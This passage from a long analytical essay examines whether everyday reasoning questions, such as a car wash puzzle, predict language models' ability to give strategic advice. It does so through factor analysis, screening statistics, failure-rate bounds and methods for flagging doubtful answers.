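GPT-5 has been tested on both everyday reasoning and diagnosis. In Wunderlich's ten runs of the car wash question, it chose driving, the correct answer, seven times. It also got 78.9 per cent of the complex medical cases right without the panel's help. A hospital that required a perfect score on the car wash question would have rejected it. The settings may have differed between the two tests, and results from one model can't establish a correlation. But they do show that a model can sometimes fail the car wash question and still be excellent at diagnosis.

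Missed urgency would be hard to predict even with a medical test. ChatGPT Health gave the correct answer all 128 times on the four textbook emergencies, but told the asthma patient to wait in 28 of 32 answers. A hospital that had screened it with only the textbook cases might reasonably have concluded that it could recognise an emergency. A good score on the car wash question would have been weaker grounds for trust, because that question is much less like the asthma case than a stroke is.

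A bad score might have been more useful, because a model that mentions a decisive fact and then ignores it could do the same with a warning sign. But to predict missed urgency, the everyday questions would probably need to include situations that get worse with time. Leaving the car in the driveway until tomorrow does no harm, but a pan of oil left smoking on the stove may catch fire while someone answers the door.

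## Whether ability in one domain carries to another

An army that screens advisers with questions about errands is assuming that ability, or failure, transfers from one domain to another. The medical studies give little reason to expect this, since even exam questions about an illness poorly predicted how well people with that illness would fare. But supporters of everyday tests can argue that, even if errands have little in common with embargoes, models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all of them, much as people do.

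### Factor analysis with three tests

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He proposed that this was due to a single general ability, which he called *g*. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, is a method for finding a few hidden dimensions, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests.

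Suppose a researcher gives a large group of models three tests, on mathematics, programming and errands. Mathematics and programming correlate at 0.72, mathematics and errands at 0.63, and programming and errands at 0.56. If a single factor accounts for all this, each test has a loading $\lambda$, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. The mathematics loading then follows from the three correlations:

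$$\lambda_{\text{maths}}^{2}=\frac{0.72\times 0.63}{0.56}=0.81,\qquad \lambda_{\text{maths}}=0.9.$$

Dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for errands. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81, 64 and 49 per cent, which average about 65 per cent. Researchers usually mean an average like this when they report how much variance one factor explains.

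Three tests can't show that there is only one factor, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, and one factor will fit most sets of positive correlations. A fourth test can check this. If it correlates with mathematics at 0.54, its loading must be 0.6, so it should correlate with programming at 0.48 and with errands at 0.42. If either correlation differs, one factor isn't enough.

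### One factor in 156 models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives their expected correlation, so even the two with the lowest loadings should correlate at about 0.58. In the same kind of analysis of people's scores, a single factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

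The best argument for everyday screening is that if the quality of strategic advice also depends heavily on the general factor, any decent test will predict it, whatever the test is about. If advice had a loading of 0.7, like the errands test in the example, the two would correlate at 0.49, even if a question about a car wash and one about an embargo had nothing else in common.

Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted tests that neuropsychologists use on people. Models had to complete patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Ten models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 benchmarks, although the tasks look different. However, scores on the image version of the pattern test correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Some reasonable tests therefore don't measure the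 general factor, and an organisation can't tell which ones do by looking at the questions.

The correlations that a factor summarises also needn't have a single cause. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor appears even without a general ability, as long as each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. The 75 per cent figure therefore doesn't establish premise 1, that everyday and strategic failures share a cause.

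### How much comes from age and size

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so comparing models from different years makes their abilities look more closely linked than they are. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first principal component, which is similar to a factor, accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, but only 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the upward trend over time. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer, who usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other.

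The general factor also seems to have weakened. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released over the following six months. Krakauer's explanation is that the laboratories all trained larger models on more data at first, and later specialised in areas such as programming and step-by-step reasoning. This is plausible, but seven models are very few for estimating either percentage. Only four models from after September 2024 had enough scores, and Krakauer acknowledges that these can't confirm a second factor.

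Across eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82. The weakest, 0.42, was between competition mathematics and WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark about ambiguous pronouns, so mathematics scores were less useful for predicting WinoGrande scores than for predicting scores on the other benchmarks.

Model size has a similar effect to age. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what size could predict. In a conventional factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared, and size accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

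Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. That seems too strong, because size leaves more than half of the factor unexplained, and 0.48 is still a substantial correlation. Kearns's alternative analysis includes size and replaces the dominant factor with three that account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But it also transforms the scores, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. When Kearns kept the transformation and left out size, the three factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up mainly because of the transformation.

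The number of factors also depends on the tests and the method. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks. Two benchmarks of factual questions, one on graduate-level science and one on trivia, belonged to different factors. Part of the disagreement with Haznitrama and colleagues probably comes from the method, because Maimon and colleagues treated the factors as uncorrelated skills, which tends to split a general ability into several factors.

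None of these analyses measures the quality of advice on a problem like an embargo, which limits their use to a buyer of strategic advice. Most of the tasks are self-contained written questions that someone can mark, so it isn't surprising that a model good at one is good at another. Advice on an embargo is a different sort of task. The loading of 0.7 in the example is only an assumption.

### What an everyday test could add

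Even if that assumption is correct, an everyday test may be unnecessary. If errands and advice have only the general factor in common, a buyer who already knows a model's score on that factor learns nothing more about its advice by testing it on errands.

Real capability scores measure the factor imperfectly, which leaves the everyday test a little to contribute. Suppose the buyer has a general score with a loading of 0.95. It correlates with advice at 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, which accounts for 44.2 per cent of the variation in advice. It also correlates with the errands test at 0.665. The share of variation that the errands test adds is

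$$\Delta R^2=\frac{(0.49-0.665\times 0.665)^2}{1-0.665^2}\approx 0.004.$$

The total rises from 44.2 to 44.6 per cent. No army would notice the improvement.

An everyday test could add more if errands and advice both depended on something narrower that the standard benchmarks don't measure, such as a habit of checking what an action requires. Among models with the same general score, those that handled errands better would then tend to give better advice. This is premise 3. Gevers and Daelemans looked for such a relation between commonsense benchmarks and other language tasks, and found none that remained after their controls and corrections.

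Krakauer's results show some signs of narrower abilities. When Krakauer removed the general component from the five core benchmarks, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Most of the other correlations became negative. The method produces negative correlations even without a trade-off between abilities, so on their own they don't support Krakauer's interpretation that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

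### Predicting performance on new tasks

Researchers can start from what a task demands instead of looking for hidden factors. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this with their ADeLe system, introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. An automated process then applied the rubrics to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

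A model's right and wrong answers show what level of each demand it can usually handle. A separate program compares these levels with a new question's demands to predict whether the model will answer correctly. In tests with 15 models, its predictions were better than those of programs that had learned directly from the text of the questions, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

This is a more promising way to connect questions about errands with questions about embargoes than a single overall score, because it could show which demands they share. But the car wash question requires no specialist knowledge and only one short step of reasoning, so its ratings would presumably be low and a strong model should pass, yet many strong models failed. Researchers would also need an answer key to check ADeLe's predictions about embargoes, and strategic advice rarely has one.

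A test can predict performance on new tasks well if it resembles them enough. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that invents two-player betting games with hidden cards, so models can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. Ten of the models then played six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Their overall ranking on these six games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on the original 50.

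When the researchers also controlled for users' ratings on LMArena, the partial rank correlation was 0.90, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.34 to 1.00. This is some evidence that a test of strategy helps predict performance on other strategic tasks beyond what the ratings predict. The interval is wide because there were only ten models, and LMArena is a weak control because it measures which answers people like. The games might have added less to the prediction if the researchers had controlled for a broader capability score.

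The games are also weak evidence of whether a model can anticipate a rival. Each match was a single deal that the players didn't remember afterwards, and models that reasoned more about their opponents didn't win more. In a separate trial, the opponent was a computer program with a fixed strategy. On five games that the researchers could solve exactly, they scored each model's response to that strategy from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when they told it the strategy (sampling error can push a score above 1) and 0.81 when they didn't. Some drop was inevitable, because nobody can respond perfectly to a strategy they don't know, but a government planning an embargo also doesn't know where its rival intends to buy steel.

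### The missing direct test

The obvious way to test premise 3 is to give the same models an everyday reasoning test and a test of strategic advice, then check whether the scores correlate among models of similar general capability. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

The closest study is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training ended. The models compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers turned these predictions into a ranking and compared it with the amounts the projects eventually raised. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved a rank correlation of 0.74, while 346 managers and three trained investors achieved between 0.04 and 0.45.

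The researchers then checked whether benchmark scores explained the differences among 19 models.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Share of variation in foresight explained |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert-level questions | 32% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 4% |

Only the result for Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant. The other two benchmarks should have done better if any decent test predicted foresight, but with 19 models, the differences between the benchmarks could easily be due to chance. The measure of foresight was also noisy. When the researchers repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the two rankings of the models correlated at only about 0.54. If one tournament's reliability is 0.54, even a perfect measure of this kind of foresight would be expected to correlate with its results at only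 $\sqrt{0.54}\approx 0.73$. Humanity's Last Exam correlated at 0.57, which is fairly good by that standard.

Csaszar and colleagues didn't include an everyday reasoning test, but some of the models they tested also answered the car wash question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best forecaster, got it right in four of Wunderlich's ten runs. GPT-5 Mini, whose forecasts correlated with the results at 0.71, never did. An investor who required a perfect score would have rejected both, just as the hospital would have rejected GPT-5. But both models came from the top of the forecasting ranking, so we can't tell from them how the two abilities relate across the other models. Forecasting how much a project will raise also doesn't involve a rival who responds to the forecast.

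Two models appear in both CORE-100, the paired test of hidden prerequisites, and the betting games. On CORE-100, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a selectivity of 0.83 and GPT-5.4 had 0.61, a large difference for that test. In the games, their ratings were nearly tied at 0.63 and 0.64 chips per game.

Payne's nuclear crisis games involved more of what strategic advice requires. At least two of the three models that played them were also given the car wash test. Wunderlich's article gives individual scores for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. It doesn't name Claude Sonnet 4, but reports that every Claude model tested except Opus 4.6 scored zero.

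| Model | Car wash | Games won | Average forecast error | Games with all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10, if tested | 67% | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 97 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 33% | 149 | 7% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the only model that passed the car wash test, won the fewest games and made the worst forecasts. Assuming Claude Sonnet 4 did score zero, the correlation between car wash scores and wins is −0.87, but this means almost nothing with only three models. If the two abilities were unrelated, Gemini 3 Flash would have had a one in three chance of winning the fewest games. Without Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation is −1, but with only two models that differ on both measures, it has to be either 1 or −1.

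The usual margin of error for a correlation makes the same point. After a standard transformation of the correlation, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

where $n$ is the number of models. With three models, this means dividing by zero, so the data don't rule out any correlation at all.

The result also depends on what counts as doing well. If doing well means avoiding all-out war, Gemini 3 Flash falls exactly halfway between the other two, and the correlation is zero. The ranking by wins in Payne's games reversed when there was a deadline, though Gemini 3 Flash came second with or without one. None of these criteria measures the quality of advice to a real government.

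A study would need about 29 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to detect one of 0.3. Detecting the predictive power an everyday test adds to general scores would usually take more models, because the added power is smaller. Closely related models also tend to make the same mistakes, so 85 models from five companies would provide less information than 85 unrelated models.

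### Precedents from people

In 2007, the psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested this directly in people. They gave 360 adults a set of tasks that became the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery. In one task, people choose among products by following a stated rule. Others test whether they abandon a bad investment after spending money on it, and whether they choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. The participants also reported which of a long list of bad outcomes they had experienced, from throwing away spoiled food to spending a night in jail.

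People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was about 0.3, so the tasks accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in reported outcomes. Some correlation remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background. This is the best human precedent for premise 3, because short hypothetical questions predicted something about people's lives that an intelligence test didn't (incremental validity).

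This precedent is modest, though, because the outcomes were self-reported and many had happened before the test. They also came from decisions in the participants' own lives, which resembled the test tasks more closely than advice about an embargo resembles a question about an errand. A later review, *Decision-making competence*, suggests that these tests may also measure motivation, emotion regulation and experience. If that is why they improve on predictions from intelligence scores alone, they might not do so for language models.

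Research on training gives less reason to expect ability to carry over. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which practice improves performance on similar tasks, from far transfer, in which it improves performance on very different ones. In a 1980 experiment, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon had a student practise remembering strings of digits. Over more than 200 hours, the number he could repeat rose from seven to 79. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat about six. Reviews of brain-training programmes, chess lessons and music lessons have likewise found little far transfer in the best-controlled studies.

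Even when people have the relevant idea, they often don't apply it to a new subject. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10 per cent of students thought of this unaided. Among students who had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, about 30 per cent solved the problem, and about 75 per cent did once the researchers suggested using the story. Many of these students evidently had the idea they needed but didn't notice that it applied, much like the models that could explain why the car had to be at the car wash only after someone asked.

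These results don't contradict the general factor. People who remember digits well may well tend to remember letters well too, even though training on digits doesn't help with letters. An everyday test could therefore predict which models give good advice when none of them has been trained for the test, but stop predicting it once developers train their models on similar questions.

Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement is closer to strategic advice. Its 284 experts made more than 80,000 forecasts and were about as accurate outside their specialities as inside them, which gives some support to testing general qualities. Style of thinking made the most difference. Experts who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions forecast more accurately than those who explained everything with one big theory.

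Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament for volunteers, who also took the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is five cents, but ten is tempting. Like the car wash question, it is easy for anyone who checks the obvious answer. In a 2015 analysis of more than 700 forecasters, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues found that people who scored higher on this test made more accurate geopolitical forecasts, but the correlation was only about 0.15. Scores on a pattern-completion test of general intelligence correlated somewhat more strongly with accuracy.

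### Why people are a poor guide to models

These patterns depend on facts about people that may not hold for models. Nearly everyone learns to run errands before learning to analyse foreign policy, so an adult who can't work out how to get a car washed probably can't plan an embargo. Language models learn about both from text, in no such order, so failing at the easier task is weaker evidence that a model will fail at the harder one.

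Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models a box-searching task. People struggled mainly to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had a complete record of their moves but still opened boxes they should have ruled out as empty. The researchers also compared which tasks and conditions were hardest for each model with those that were hardest for 11 people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched each other. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative, so how hard people found a task was little or no help in predicting how hard these models would find it.

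People also have fairly stable habits. In *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence*, researchers tested people's decision-making at age 19 and again at 30 and found that their scores were fairly stable. A model's habits, however, can change with the wording of a single question. One task in the adult test battery measures resistance to framing, which means giving the same answer when only the description of a choice changes. A person's score is a reasonable summary of how they respond to such changes, but a model's resistance to framing seems to depend on the setting.

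*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that framing affected models about 100 times less than it typically affects people in institutional decisions governed by clear rules. But in *Framing Matters* (2026), presenting the same facts differently, such as by changing how vivid the story was or which values it emphasised, changed 28.6 per cent of models' decisions on average. A buyer who had seen only the first result might have trusted a model to advise on cases where a more vivid account of the same events would change its recommendation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) also notes that models with stronger task performance don't necessarily give stable advice.

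People judge models much as they would judge each other. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people revise their expectations of a model after seeing it answer a question correctly or incorrectly. People's inferences were consistent enough for a computer program to predict, but the models often didn't perform as people expected.

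The mismatch can make a more capable model riskier to use. When mistakes could do serious harm, people should rely on a model only for questions they are confident it can answer. Vafa and colleagues found that, in such cases, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because correct answers elsewhere had led people to trust these models on questions they got wrong. A commander who sees a model answer the car wash question correctly could likewise put too much trust in its advice on a war.

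## How many unfit advisers a test would pass

Nobody has measured how well an everyday test predicts the quality of strategic advice, but we can calculate how many unfit models a test of a given accuracy would pass. This lets us examine premise 4, which requires the test to predict that quality well enough to sort the models an organisation is considering. The accuracies, shares of unfit models and costs in the worked examples are invented for illustration.

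### A hundred candidates

Three numbers determine what a screen lets through. Its sensitivity is the share of unfit systems it fails, and its specificity is the share of fit systems it passes. The base rate is the share of all candidates that are unfit.

Suppose 30 of 100 candidate systems are unfit to advise, and a test rejects 70 per cent of the unfit ones and passes 80 per cent of the fit ones.

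| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Fit | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

An organisation that picks one of the 65 passing systems at random has a 14 per cent chance of getting an unfit one, compared with 30 per cent if it doesn't test. But the test also rejects 35 systems, 14 of which are fit.

Here, the test catches 70 per cent of unfit systems, and 60 per cent of the systems that fail it are unfit. The gap between these figures can be much larger, because the second depends on the base rate. The two are easy to confuse. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed their colleagues making this mistake in 1955.

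| Unfit systems per 100 | Systems that pass | Unfit among them | Systems that fail | Fit among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 3 (4%) | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| 30 | 65 | 9 (14%) | 35 | 14 (40%) |
| 60 | 50 | 18 (36%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. A company selling it could truthfully quote those figures to two armies, even though one would end up with nine times the other's share of unfit advisers.

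Doctors can measure the base rate of a disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a blood measure that caught 98 per cent of significant prostate cancers in a group of 2,162 men but cleared only 16 per cent of the men without one. Of the men it flagged, 26 per cent had the cancer. Doctors could calculate these figures because every man also had a biopsy. Strategic advice has no equivalent of a biopsy, so nobody knows which row of the table applies to an army.

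### From a correlation to a pass list

Studies of tests more often report a correlation than a sensitivity. To convert one into the other, suppose that test scores and advice quality both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An organisation passes the better half of models on the test and hopes to get the better half for advice. If the correlation is $r$, the share of passing models that really are in the better half for advice is

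$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

This gives 56 per cent for a correlation of 0.2, 67 per cent for 0.5 and 80 per cent for 0.8, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

The formula comes from geometry. In standard units, a model's advice score is $r$ times its test score plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an independent random part. If we plot the test score against the random part, the models form a round cloud. The models that pass the test fill one half of the cloud, and the better advisers fill another half, rotated from the first by the angle $\arccos r$. With no correlation, this is a right angle, so only half of the passing models are among the better advisers. As the correlation rises, the angle shrinks and the halves overlap more.

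The test in the example of 100 systems was a good one by this standard, because under the same bell-curve assumption it would need a correlation of about 0.7 with the quality of advice. The commonsense benchmarks had average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.38 with other language tasks. Correlations that size would put about 60 per cent of the passing models in the better half.

A stricter pass mark raises the share of fit advisers among those that pass, but it also rejects more fit ones. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell worked out what share of the people an employer selects will succeed, given the test's correlation with success, the share of applicants selected and the share who would succeed if all were selected. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for such calculations, gives an example with a correlation of 0.35 and a pool in which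 half the applicants are fit. If the employer selects only the top fifth, 70 per cent of those selected are fit, compared with 61 per cent for the top half. But selecting only the top fifth turns away 72 per cent of the fit applicants.

Adding a second test may improve selection little more than raising the pass mark on the first. In the guide's example, two tests correlate at 0.40 and 0.35 with success and at 0.30 with each other. About 30 per cent of applicants beat the median on both, and 71 per cent of these are fit. If an employer used only the better test and took its top 30 per cent, 69 per cent of them would be fit.

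### When all the candidates are strong

These calculations assume that the organisation chooses from the same wide range of models that researchers used to find the correlation. An army would usually compare only a few leading models. Correlations shrink in such a narrow group, an effect statisticians call range restriction. *Direct Selection* illustrates this with two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores correlate at 0.66 in general but at only 0.43 among students who scored at least 1,200 on the SAT.

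Suppose a test correlates with advice at 0.7 across all models, and the candidates' test scores spread only 40 per cent as widely as everyone's. With $u=0.4$ for the narrower spread, the standard formula, which Quantargo's *range.correction* gives in reverse, is

$$r_{\text{candidates}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}=\frac{0.7\times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.51+0.49\times 0.16}}\approx 0.37.$$

The test has lost half its correlation with the candidates' advice, but that advice still varies about 0.77 times as much as it does among all models (the denominator). The lost correlation would matter less if the candidates' advice were nearly the same.

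If 30 of 100 such candidates were unfit and the test still failed 35, then at a correlation of 0.37 it would pass 14 or 15 unfit systems instead of nine. About 22 per cent of the passing systems would then be unfit. A smaller share of strong candidates might be unfit to begin with, which would help, but the test would do less to reduce that share.

The formula applies when organisations choose their candidates by scores on the test itself. Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that this is rare, because selection nearly always happens on something else. An army would probably draw up its shortlist by general capability. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 with both the everyday test and advice, and the shortlisted models' general scores spread 40 per cent as widely as before. This removes 84 per cent of the variance in general scores, and the correlation between the test and advice becomes

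$$\frac{0.7-0.84\times 0.8\times 0.8}{1-0.84\times 0.8^2}\approx 0.35.$$

The everyday scores on this shortlist would still be spread 68 per cent as widely as before. Someone who applied the first formula to those scores alone would expect a correlation of 0.55, so a wide spread of test scores doesn't show that the test still works.

### What a clean record proves

A model can also pass by luck. Ten correct answers out of ten, the score that five of Wunderlich's 53 models got on the car wash question, looks like proof of reliability. But if a model fails with probability $p$, its chance of ten clean runs is $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest failure rate that 95 per cent confidence allows is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

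$$p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26.$$

A model with a perfect score could therefore still be wrong about a quarter of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same bound to programs that control simulated robots and calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are needed for 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

If a model does not fail in any of more than about 30 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had never had a disaster in a particular operation. An examiner therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure to put that limit at 1 per cent. A hospital that consulted such a model 10,000 times a year could still get about 100 bad answers.

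Rarer failures quickly become impractical to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports on a model that sometimes wrote insecure code for comparing passwords. It typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, but that didn't show how often it would make them. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that extra training had made the mistake rarer.

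Their lower-compute method reverses the effect of the extra training and continues in the same direction, past the model's original state, until the mistake is common. It measures the mistake rate there and extrapolates back to estimate how often the real models make the mistake. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. This is impressive, but the method requires the model's internal probabilities from both before and after the training, which a buyer of a closed commercial model doesn't have.

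The limits also apply only to the questions the examiner asked. Three hundred correct answers to the car wash question bound only how often the model gets that question wrong. To bound its failure rate on errands, the examiner needs a representative sample of 300 different errands that people ask about, and even that result wouldn't bound its failure rate on questions about embargoes.

Some statisticians object to relying on such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use everything they know about an event, and that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one model has ten clean runs and another has failed 60 of 300, or 20 per cent. Their upper limits are 26 per cent and about 24 per cent, so a buyer who compares limits will choose the second model. But if the buyer initially considered all failure rates equally likely,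 there is a 91 per cent chance that the first model fails less than 20 per cent of the time. The less-tested model is probably the better choice, and a few dozen more runs would help to check this.

### Errors of different sizes

A pass mark counts mistakes, but an organisation also cares how bad they are. Suppose one adviser errs in 10 per cent of answers, and each error costs 1 unit. Another errs in only 2 per cent, but a tenth of its errors cost 100 units and the rest cost 1. The average cost per answer is 0.10 for the first and

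$$0.018\times 1+0.002\times 100\approx 0.22$$

for the second. The second adviser makes a fifth as many mistakes and does twice as much damage.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues measured how large a model's errors were on a difficult statistical task in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026). They had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 programs for a 2016 competition, in which experts had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets without seeing the data first. Three of the programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the human field. Five failed catastrophically, and two of these had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The experts' programs were better on average and far more consistent.

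Some smaller errors are probably more dangerous than the largest ones, because nobody would believe a treatment effect of 100 billion standard deviations. One of the five failed programs had a typical error of about 3, which a hurried reader might accept. The human teams had also entered a competition and presumably checked their work. But the study shows that repeating a task can reveal a problem that an average score hides. A buyer who ran the task once could easily have seen one of the eight good programs.

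Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how serious their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) rated the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The error rate left 64.5 per cent of the variation in the models' severity profiles unexplained. Some of that variation must be noise, because there were only 21 models and few severe errors. Most minor errors were slips in recalling facts, while fabrication was the most prominent kind of severe error.

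It is hard to measure severity with an everyday test because all the mistakes on it have minor consequences. Someone who follows a model's advice to walk to the car wash wastes a few minutes, and that answer doesn't show whether the model's worst advice on an embargo would lose a contract or start a war.

### Rejecting a model or flagging an answer

An organisation can use a model that sometimes fails and send its doubtful answers to a person, instead of accepting or rejecting the model as a whole. This keeps the model's good answers, but the organisation needs a way to tell which answers are doubtful. The main candidates are disagreement among the model's repeated answers to the same question, the model's stated confidence, and disagreement with a second model.

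Repeated sampling is the best-studied check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 answers to each question per run. The correlation between how much the answers agreed and whether the most common one was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model gained least from the check. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52 per cent. In a smaller trial with Claude models, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 36 per cent for Opus 4.7, so an organisation would have to measure this rate for its own model.

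Models also differ in how much checking their flagged answers would require. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested small models on financial questions and counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Confident wrong answers made up 19 per cent of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14 per cent from Gemma-2-9B and 5 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B. If a bank had a person check every answer that wasn't unanimous, it would check about 18 per cent of Qwen's answers and catch roughly a third of its mistakes. With Llama, it would check 64 per cent of the answers and catch nearly nine in ten mistakes. Llama was less accurate than Qwen overall, but its unchecked answers would be more reliable.

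Stated confidence needs only one answer, but it seems less dependable than repeated sampling. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that the stated confidence of a model running on a user's own device averaged about 99 per cent. Only repeated sampling reliably separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones on both kinds of question tested. Ding's comparison on 50 science questions was less clear, because the differences between the signals were well within the margin of error.

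A second model can catch mistakes that the first repeats every time. *Anchor and Check* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording the question and asking other models each exposed errors that repeated sampling had missed. But different models also share mistakes. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50 to 71 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 38 per cent expected by chance. Each comparison rests on 15 questions or fewer, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. Still, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts would be.

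Consequence-blind reasoning is hard to catch with any of these flags. Thirty-three of Wunderlich's models never chose driving in ten reruns, so repeated sampling would have marked "walk" as a reliable answer. Most of them would also have agreed with each other. Checking for disagreement catches advisers that are unsure, so it can miss a model that always follows the same misleading cue.

A check on strategic advice can also flag too much. In the nuclear-policy scenarios, flagging any disagreement among a model's five answers would have sent more than half of the escalation prompts to a person. Some of that disagreement may have been reasonable, since a close decision can go either way. The reviewer would also need to know enough to decide on the embargo, and a crisis may not leave enough time for the review.

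### Whether a fail should count for more than a pass

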